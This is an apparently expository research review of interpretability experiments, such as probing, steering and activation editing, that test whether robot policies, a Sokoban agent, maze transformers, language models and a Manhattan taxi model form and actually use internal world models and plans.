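The combined direction steadily raised the target quantity at 138 of 140 states across seven quantities. It almost exactly matched the best direction computed from the simulator. The direction from the present-position probe often had the opposite of the intended effect, and it moved the white mug away from its plate at all 20 states tested. Similarly, when Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's activations towards "further along", the policy did not act as if it were further along.

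So the probe accurately predicts the effects of small changes to the policy's action chunk, and reading a quantity is clearly different from controlling it. But the tester used the probe's predictions to choose the shift, so the experiment would work just as well on a policy that never predicts where a mug will end up.

### Forcing several actions from the same state

A stronger test needs actions that the activations do not already give away:

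1. Pick states in which the same action has different results, such as an arm holding a mug and an arm beside one.
2. Save each state and record the activations before the robot moves.
3. Restore the state repeatedly and force a different chunk each time. Include the policy's own choice, doing nothing, and chunks the policy would practically never choose, such as opening the gripper while carrying the mug.
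4. Report the probe's scores for the policy's usual actions and the forced ones separately, using runs it did not train on.
5. Score only the differences between actions from the same state.

In the last step, the tester scores the probe on $y_{ij}-\bar y_i$, where $y_{ij}$ is the result of action $j$ from state $i$ and $\bar y_i$ is the average result for that state. Suppose the arm is holding a mug 9 centimetres above the table. Lifting raises it to 15 centimetres, waiting leaves it at 9, and opening the gripper drops it to 0. The average is 8, so the differences are +7, +1 and −8. A probe that ignores which action is taken must make the same prediction for all three, so it explains none of these differences, however accurately it decodes the action the policy intended.

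Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, use a similar score for explicit world models. They change an action slightly, then compare the predicted change in the result, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, $\Delta$:

$$AP=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

If a harder push moves a cube 4 centimetres further and the model predicts 3, the score is 0.25. A model that predicts no extra movement scores 1.

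They retrained the predictive part of one model on either successful demonstrations or demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both versions had about the same error in predicted states, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% more accurately in cube pushing and 48% more accurately in peg insertion. Pandya's simulated detours showed the same pattern. A probe trained only on a policy's usual actions will probably have the same weakness, so its training data should include the forced actions too.

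A good score on forced actions doesn't show whether the network or the probe worked out the result. If a model outputs its action one number at a time, as OpenVLA does, a tester could replace those numbers with a different action and read the activations that follow. The tester could then use a linear probe with the same weights for every action, so the network itself would have to combine the action with the scene. A failure would be hard to interpret, because nothing in the model's training rewards it for working out results after it has chosen an action.

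The test must also require the policy itself to predict the effects of its actions. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 action chunks from π0.5, ran the first five actions of each in a simulator, and used their success probe to help choose among the results. On a plate-pushing task, this gave a success rate of 44.3%, compared with 26.7% for the policy's default choice and 33.7% for a sample picked at random. But the simulator computed the effects of the actions, so the policy did not have to predict them. The selection rule also favoured chunks that succeeded or earned more reward in the simulator, so some of the gain may not have come from the probe.

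### Evidence from physical robots

The best hardware evidence concerns the robot's choices. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 on a real arm, using probes trained on 50 ordinary runs of each task. When the arm had to pick up a mug full of coffee, steering raised the share of grasps by the handle from 14% to 74%, compared with 46% for the better prompt and 38% for an earlier method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. In another task, the unmodified policy chose a banana over a metal fork for a blender in 52% of runs, and the steered policy did so in all 50 of its runs.

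The activations therefore carry information about which grasp or object the robot is heading for, and changing them changes what a physical robot does. The experiment doesn't show that the policy represents what a fork would do to a blender. Probes for intended movements were about a third less accurate on recordings of real robots than in simulation, although probes for the present state were about as accurate on both.

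None of these studies forced alternative actions on a physical robot and compared the results with a probe's predictions. Gaggar and colleagues' score requires exact resets, as Pandya's test did, so it works only in simulation for now. A tester with a real arm could have it choose randomly among a few safe movements in each trial. The scene would no longer determine the action, so a probe could not predict the outcome just from what the policy usually does in that scene. But no two trials would start from exactly the same state, so this would take many more runs than a test in simulation.

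## Editing internal states to test whether the agent plans with them

A probe may read the layout of a flat from a robot's memory even if the robot never uses it. Suppose the memory is a list of numbers $h$, the next layer of the network multiplies it by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a direction for which $Wv=0$. Then

$$W(h+v)=Wh+Wv=Wh$$

Anything the memory stores along $v$ has no effect on the next layer, but a probe can still read it. To find out whether the robot uses a stored fact, a tester can change the fact inside the network, leave the flat alone, and see what the robot does:

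1. Find the representation. For example, train a linear probe to tell whether the door between the kitchen and the bedroom is open. The probe's weights for "closed" form a vector $w$.
2. Write down what should happen. If the robot is in the kitchen and the mug is in the bedroom, "closed" should send it through the hall. If the mug is in the hall, the edit should change nothing.
3. Run the robot and replace its activations $g$ with $g+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The real door stays open.
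4. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, added in the same places.

Testers have to predict how an edit will change behaviour before they make it, because almost any large edit changes behaviour somehow, and they can usually find an explanation afterwards. The random edits show how often disruption alone produces the predicted result.

The method became well known through the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) studied a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network's activations represented the board, and changing the colour of a disc in that representation made the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that adding a single vector was enough to make such an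 edit, once the probe labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Researchers have since edited many other networks, including the Manhattan taxi model and robot policies such as π0.5.

### A Sokoban agent with no explicit model

The Othello network predicts moves but has no goal to plan for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses edits to test for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

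The agent learned by trial and error and has no component that predicts the next board. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent updates all three layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever will;
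- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever will.

Both facts are about the future, so the experimenters took the correct answers from what the agent later did. A linear probe that received only a square's 32 numbers predicted both facts far better than a probe that received the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares helped little, so the memory for each square seems to contain that square's part of the plan.

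The decoded directions, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the published examples, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent sometimes kept to the longer one.

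The plans also improved with extra computation. The experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely over those ticks.

### Making the agent take the longer route

For the edits, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The experimenters added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes or five random vectors, with standard deviations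 for the random edits:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The edits clearly worked, but random edits also worked surprisingly often. Disturbing the squares on the short route is probably sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. In several cases, the standard deviation of the random edits' success rate was about as large as the average, so some random vectors worked often and others hardly ever. A tester who tried only one could have got almost any result, and even five is a small sample. The result is clearest for boxes at the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

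Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced the success of edits to the agent's route much more than the success of edits to the box's route. The edits to the agent's route therefore seem to work mainly by making squares unattractive. An agent that avoided marked squares without planning might respond in much the same way.

### Evidence of planning over learned reactions

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Behavior that looks like planning could instead come from a large set of learned reactions, such as "push a box onto a target if the target is next to it".

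Some of the evidence fits both an agent that plans and one that only reacts. A future move is partly predictable from the present board, so decoding it doesn't prove that the agent planned it, although an agent that only reacts has little reason to store moves for distant squares. The agent began to benefit from extra computation at about the same point in training as its plans became decodable, but many abilities improve early in training.

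The results of a test with corridors are harder to explain if the agent only reacts and doesn't plan. The agent starts near a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor, and the agent needs to reach another box and target at the far end. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, it should need more computation for longer corridors, and it did. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra computation steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

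The most convincing edit was tested on 200 similar levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra computation. The experimenters added a vector to the entrance square that meant "the agent will step here on its way into the corridor". The vector contained nothing about the box, but when it was added at the second layer, the agent was highly successful, which required pushing the box out of the way. Changing one part of the plan had changed a different action that conflicted with it, as we would expect from an agent that checks whether its plans fit together. If the agent were only reacting to a nearby box and target, its reaction should not depend on where it will walk later.

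Sokoban suits this agent unusually well, because the agent's memory has the same grid as the board and each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also tried Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and found little evidence of the kind of plan they had looked for in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps, but they could not tell whether it also stored directions for single squares.

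They suspect that the Mini PacMan agent plans towards a nearby goal, such as a pill that lets it eat ghosts, and that their probes found only something correlated with the real plan. Their reported results for this agent come from probes, not edits, so the results show that it encodes some of its future path but not that it uses this information to plan.

### The mechanism behind the plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on Sokoban, explains how a separately trained network of the same design builds a plan. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each of which contains one number per square. Based on hand labelling, the paper reports that 59 channels carry the plan directly. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

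To test these labels, they wiped the values the channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Wiping all 59 channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

They also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action:

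| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that store only the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Agent movements, using a probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because any agent must represent its next action somewhere, and overwriting that representation will change what the agent does whether or not it has a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion seems too strong for boxes, where interventions using the probe worked nearly as well as interventions on the channels.

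The best evidence of a world model comes from the weights that connect the channels. Some weights copy a "box right" value from one square to the next one on the right, where the box would be after the push. Others work backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route is left.

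These weights encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model. They tested this account by editing the weights. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They analysed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

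### Adding a passage to a maze

Researchers can also edit the map an agent plans with and let the agent make its own plan. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to read a maze as a list of connections between squares and write out the route from start to finish. The two models they studied, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively.

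They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This meant they did not have to specify in advance what a map should look like. As a control, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the model behaved as before. Terry had a separate feature for each connection in the maze. Stan represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one that was active for all connections.

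The experimenters then switched features on or off and checked whether the model's route suited the altered maze. In one example, they switched on the feature for a passage that did not exist, and Terry's route went through it. This is good evidence that the model uses its map, because the edit changed only a connection and the model worked out the new route itself.

Adding connections worked better than removing them, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Only Terry's results allow a fair comparison. Stan's removals all failed, but only because the mazes used for them listed more connections than Stan could handle. Another possible explanation is that a removed connection is still in the text of the maze, so later layers may be able to recover it.

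Stan's pair of features may also explain why earlier researchers failed to edit such models. They used a single direction from a linear probe, which would have disturbed the general feature as well as the specific one. A failed edit may therefore mean that the tester identified the representation badly.

### Maps that models form but fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), language models seem to have formed a good map of a grid but made little use of it. Lepori and colleagues gave each square of the grid an arbitrary word and showed the models a random walk over the grid as a list of words. After enough of the list, words for neighbouring squares had similar activations, so the activations resembled the grid. They call a representation *deployable* if it helps cause the model's response, and *inert* if it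 can be decoded but doesn't help cause the response.

The model continued the walk with a valid next word when the walk was part of its own reply, but it often failed when the same kind of walk was in the user's message and a few formatting symbols separated the walk from the answer. Its activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. The best of four open models scored about 40% on a grid of 16 squares. When the experimenters wrote out each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not their only difficulty. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

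These results suggest that the model did not use the representations, but the experimenters inferred this from its failures, without editing its internal states. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) made such edits in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They also put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with a different assignment of words to squares. Accuracy rose, although a probe read the grid no better than before.

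They then removed the grid from the activations. If $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the words and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that the probe uses, the edit is

$$h\leftarrow h-\Pi(h-\bar h)$$

The grid edit leaves every word with the same value along the probe's directions. A control edit removed the same number of random directions, matched in size. The extra damage from the grid edit, compared with the control, was greater when the model had seen solved examples than when it had not. The examples had therefore made the model rely more on a map it already had. They also had other effects, such as helping it rule out wrong answers, so better use of the map explains only part of the improvement. A test of whether an agent uses its map applies only to the prompt and task in that test.

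### How edits mislead

An edit can produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason, or fail although the agent does use the information. The table lists three common problems:

| Problem | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit pushes activations outside their normal range | Success falls as the edit gets stronger | Vary the strength, and compare the edited activations with ordinary ones |
| The edit works through a pathway the network does not normally use | Editing one direction has more effect than replacing the whole state that contains it | Remove the part of the direction that nothing reads, or keep later activity within its normal range |
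| The network has another copy of the information | A new probe can still read the original fact after the edit | Erase the fact, retrain the probe and repeat |

Edits can easily push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all of a network's normal states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Both values occur in normal states, but never together. The paper found that three popular editing methods all produced unusual states. Such a state is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in directions that later layers ignore. In the Sokoban experiments, edits that were too strong succeeded less often, which Bush and colleagues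 attribute to abnormal activations.

The problem of the unused pathway is harder to spot, because the edit succeeds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates it with a small network, which we can adapt to a door. Three units feed an output that should be 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed:

- Unit 1 stores whether the door is open, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, and the output counts it twice.
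- Unit 3 stores whether the door is open, and the output counts it once.

The network actually uses unit 3. Suppose a tester instead edits the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, copying its value from a run with an open door into a run with a closed one. Unit 1 differs by 1 between the runs, and the edit spreads this difference over both units, raising each by 0.5. The output includes twice the value of unit 2, so it rises by 1, just as it would if unit 3 had changed.

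Two checks expose this. If the tester drops unit 1 from the direction, the edit has no effect, because unit 2 is 0 in both runs. Copying units 1 and 2 in full also has no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real language model in which editing one misleading direction reduced the preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole component that contained it gave −8%. When editing a direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole component, that is only a warning, because this also happened with a direction that passed the other checks. The paper also notes Wu and colleagues' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

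Measuring how unusual the edited activations are does not solve the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways. They then scored several detectors of such edits, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two standard measures of distance from normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on any task.

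A better check keeps each later unit within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When only the combination of units was abnormal, its score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and no version of the check was reliable.

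The danger seems greatest when the tester searches for the edit that best changes the answer. When Liu and Chen trained edits this way on the pronoun task, at least 81% of the successes relied mainly on the more visible kinds of planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, such abnormal activity explained at most 0.8% of successes, but in Qwen2.5-7B it explained about 30% in one deliberately restricted search. The Sokoban probes were trained to predict the agent's future moves, not to change them, so their training was less likely to find such a pathway. But comparing the probes with random vectors doesn't rule out that it did.

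A second copy of a fact causes the opposite error. Editing one copy changes nothing, so the tester concludes that the agent does not use the fact. Matsutani and colleagues expected one edit to leave copies behind, because it removed only two to four of at least 2,560 directions. They therefore retrained the probe and erased what it found 20 times, at every layer.

The best layer to edit may also differ from the best layer to probe. In a nine-layer version of the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues could decode the plans for boxes at layers 6, 7 and 8. The probe was somewhat more accurate at layer 8, but edits to the box's route worked much better at layer 6. They suspect that the agent changes these plans only at layer 6. A tester who edited only layer 8 could have concluded that the agent hardly used its plan.

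## A case where behaviour and internals disagree: the Manhattan taxi model

Vafa and colleagues judged from behaviour that none of their three taxi models had a coherent map of Manhattan, not even the best one, which was trained on random walks. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues probed and edited that model's internal states and found a nearly complete street map. They concluded that the model makes illegal turns because it sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on that map.

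### Reading the intersections and the streets

The model has 48 layers, and after each move every layer produces a list of 1,600 numbers, called activations. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the overall average to get the intersection's *feature*. They decoded the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

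At layer 18, this gave the right intersection at 99.7% of steps in new rides. This average could still hide a few intersections that the model hardly represents, so they also scored each intersection separately. Decoding was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections tested, and the lowest accuracy was 77.8%.

A map also needs the streets between the intersections, and Beckmann and colleagues tested for these in two ways:

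- In the *steering test*, they inserted one intersection's feature, fed the model a move such as "N", and checked which feature grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the feature of the intersection at the other end, out of 4,516 candidates. For 93.3%, the right one was in the top five.
- In the *probing test*, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions. From the activations during a ride, each probe had to predict where its move would lead, whether or not the taxi made that move. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the answers were shuffled.

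Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. The features also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.988), so a probe for "north" might compute part of the answer itself by shifting every position up a block. The steering test avoids this because the network has to compute the next position, but the test replaces most of the ride with averaged activations, which never occur in normal use.

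### Teleporting the taxi

To find out whether the model uses its encoded position, Beckmann and colleagues changed it. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at $X$, they edited the activations $h$ at layer 11:

$$h\leftarrow h+1.5\,u_T-1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the features of the two intersections. The edit succeeds if the model's next move is the one that leads from $T$ to the destination.

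The edit succeeded in 93% of 200 scenes. The model never made that move without an edit, and made it in 8% of scenes when the edit used the features of random intersections. The experimenters had used the same 200 scenes to choose the strength of the edit, which could inflate the result. But they then ran the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes, and it worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

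The encoded position is enough to identify the legal moves, but not to choose among them. For that choice, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. They found a plane in the activations where the angle matches the direction of the destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees (guessing would give 90). When they overwrote the angle at every step, the taxi travelled in the new direction, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

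Removing the compass had a very different effect from moving the taxi. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, it cut the share of rides that reached the destination from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane left the share at 94%. More than 99% of the moves were still legal without the compass, so the model can follow the streets without heading towards the destination.

Another experiment tested how the model tracks its position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the experimenters erased the position information from all the earlier steps, and the accuracy of decoding the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7%, and erasing random directions in the model's activations instead had no effect. The model therefore updates a running estimate from recent positions rather than retracing the whole ride, so it can have a good map and still lose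 track of where it is.

### How a faithful map yields illegal moves

The model has to fit thousands of intersection features into a small space. About 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them, so the features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, compared with 90 degrees if there were no overlap.

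Let $h$ now stand for the activations minus their overall average, and let $u_T$ and $u_L$ be the features of the true intersection and a wrong one, scaled to length 1. The *position signal* is $w=h\cdot u_T$, and the rest of $h$, written $\varepsilon$, acts mostly as noise. The wrong intersection becomes more active than the true one when $h\cdot u_L>h\cdot u_T$, which is the same as

$$\varepsilon\cdot u_L>w\,(1-u_L\cdot u_T)$$

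If the position signal is 400, the noise must contribute more than 140 to activate an intersection with a similar feature ($u_L\cdot u_T=0.65$), and more than 368 to activate an almost unrelated one (0.08). If the signal drops to 171, these thresholds fall to about 60 and 157. A weak signal therefore makes mistakes more likely, including mistakes that activate intersections with little in common with the true one.

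The taxi model can often mistake one intersection for another without making an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. If it confuses two corners where the legal moves are north and east, its next move will still be legal, and its memory of recent positions can then correct the error. Vafa and others had treated this kind of grouping as a flaw in their inductive bias tests of networks. In the taxi model, the grouping exists alongside a detailed map and prevents some illegal moves.

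The position signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. In the training data, a ride typically starts nine moves from its destination. The *stress test* uses the random pairs of places from which Vafa and colleagues drew their tangled map, and the median distance between them is 32 moves. Positions where the model had taken at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in the stress test. Those stress-test positions accounted for 57% of the rides that left the streets.

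Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves in the stress test by what was happening inside the model just before. They then removed the noise from the position code and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell:

| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens inside the model | Fall in probability after removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a fairly similar feature is most active | 80% |
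| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones also affect the move | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | An almost unrelated intersection is most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop appears, and the noise is unusually high | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were due to chance, since the model samples its moves according to their probabilities. The experimenters also deliberately pushed healthy states towards a wrong intersection. This made up to 48% of the next moves illegal, and all of those illegal moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random pushes caused illegal moves in at most 12% of cases.

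The same explanation applies to the detours. A single forced turn hardly affects the position signal, but repeated forced turns take the taxi far from its destination late in the ride.

A model can fail the compression test even when it represents its starting location correctly. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and decoded the correct intersection from the model's internal state for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The model lost track of its location during the long continuations, which is why moving the destination further away lowered the score so much.

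### Strengthening the position signal

If lost positions cause the failures, restoring the position should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature after every move and repeated the three tests:

| Test | Unedited | With position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detours at up to three quarters of moves, rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
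| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair clearly helped, but most of the failures on detours and compression remained. The edit used one layer and one fixed strength, so a better edit might fix more of them. Some failures may be unrelated to position. In about 11% of the detour rides, for example, the unedited model made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place. The repair also needs a tester to supply the true position, so it doesn't make the model itself more reliable.

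Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly, but their 2024 paper contains a point in their favour. They define recovering a map as accepting exactly the legal sequences of moves, and the random-walk model fails that standard whatever is inside it. The new evidence undermines the further claim that the model's internal map must be incoherent.

The second is their control with scattered errors, which gave a much cleaner map than the model's routes did. Beckmann and colleagues can explain the difference if the model's errors come in runs, and some evidence suggests they do. After the wrong intersection became most active, the model recovered within five moves only 68% of the time. However, their analysis of a ride ends at the first illegal move, after which the taxi has no true position, while the map drawing also uses later moves. A direct test would be to give a program the correct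 street map, make it lose track of its position as often as the model does, and see whether its routes produce an equally tangled map.

### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two other taxi models and on two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues. One of the smaller models had ordinary training, and the other also learned to predict its own next internal state:

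| Model | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Intersections where teleporting usually works | Streets, probing test | Compass error when steered | Stress test, no illegal move | Detours, destination reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
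| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-state prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The two models trained on shortest paths have poor maps by these measures too, so the behavioural tests were apparently right about two of the three original models. Their maps seem to be poor mainly because of the type of training data. The noisy-shortest-path model has the same design as the large random-walk model and processed more training data (8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion), but its map is far worse.

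The two studies measured different things, so the 12.7% figure can be true even though a linear probe in the original study identified the shortest-path model's current intersection with an accuracy of 0.91.

The two studies differ in their decoders, among other things. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe, which can learn to ignore other information in the activations, such as the destination. Beckmann and colleagues compared the activations with the average for each intersection, so irrelevant differences also affected the result. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, they tried both methods. The trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the original result, and the comparison with averages was right 53.9% of the time.

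The studies also measured success differently. The 0.91 is a share of steps, while the 12.7% is the share of intersections that meet a strict threshold. Suppose a town has ten intersections, and out of every 100 visits, 91 are to the main square and one is to each of the other nine. A decoder that is always right about the square and always wrong elsewhere scores 91% by steps, but only one intersection in ten passes. A decoder that is right 89% of the time at every intersection also has a high average, but no intersection passes. The shortest-path data come from real taxi rides, which presumably use some streets much more than others, so both uneven traffic and the strict threshold may have contributed to the gap between the two figures.

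A trained probe can find much of the shortest-path model's information about its position, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model lacks this information at 87% of intersections. It does lack a clear, consistent feature for each place. Teleporting the model succeeded in only 26.8% of scenes on average, compared with more than 80% for each of the random-walk models.

The probe decoded position better than the averages did, but its directions worked less well for editing. On the shortest-path model, edits along the probe's directions succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits along the averages. A tester who wants to both read and edit a position may need a different direction for each.

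### Which capacities develop separately

The shortest-path models represent the streets badly, but they do have a working goal compass. Steering it sends the taxi within about 25 degrees of the chosen direction. This would explain why the models do well on ordinary trips and fail after detours, since the compass and some familiar routes are often enough until a detour forces the taxi off those routes.

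Beckmann and colleagues saw the same separation over time when they trained a small random-walk model and tested it at intervals:

| Training step | Intersections whose feature gives exactly the legal moves | Compass error | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Stress test, no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% |
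| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% |

The model learned the compass and the legal moves first. It learned to localise reliably later, and its success on the stress test rose as localisation improved. This is one training run, so the order may differ in others.

The first row is also a reason for some caution about the method. At that stage, most features already gave the right legal moves, but nearly every ride in the stress test went off the streets. Because the features are averaged over many visits, which cancels noise, they can look accurate before the model can use them reliably during a single ride.

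The same run showed a weakness in the compression score. At step 200, the model scored 0.404, not far below its final 0.484, even though only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on the streets. The model got credit for treating two routes to the same place alike, but it did so because it continued both wrongly. The compression score is therefore informative only for a model that can already do the task reasonably well.

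### Training a model to predict its next internal state

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier move whenever it needs to, so its training gives it little reason to keep a compact summary of where it is. Teoh and colleagues' method, *next-latent prediction*, adds such a reason. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$ (here, the next move) and has to predict the transformer's next state:

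$$\hat h_{t+1}=p_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

Training penalises the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$, and in the taxi experiment the network also had to predict up to eight moves ahead. The extra network isn't needed once training ends.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and the next state perfectly, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, because one could generate the whole future from $h_t$ alone by alternately predicting a move and updating the state. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that $h_t$ is a *compact* summary. A state that stored the complete list of past moves would also satisfy it, and would still differ between two routes to the same corner. This may partly explain why the trained model's compression score, 0.71 in their tests, is well short of 1.

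In practice, next-latent prediction made the model's states more compact. By one measure, the number of dimensions the states effectively use fell from 160 to 53. However, a rival method that predicts several future moves directly reached 58 and did equally well on detours (95%). Next-latent prediction's clearest advantage over that rival was in compression, where the rival scored 0.64.

Beckmann and colleagues' two small models had the same design and amount of training, so comparing them is fair. The measurements suggest that next-latent prediction raised the probing score for streets from 81.9% to 94.8%, which makes sense, because predicting the next state requires knowing where a move leads. It also seems to have reduced how often a wrong intersection became most active during the stress test, from 0.56% of steps to 0.24%. Teleporting worked about equally well in both models.

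The steering test for streets gave the opposite result. The right intersection was among the top five for 39.7% of streets in the ordinary small model and 17.5% in the one with next-latent prediction. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probing test more, partly because its scores rise steadily during training, while the steering scores rise and then fall. They suspect that the steering test fails because it supplies only one past position, when these models normally rely on several. This explanation is plausible but untested, so the evidence that the smaller models represent streets well comes mostly from probes.

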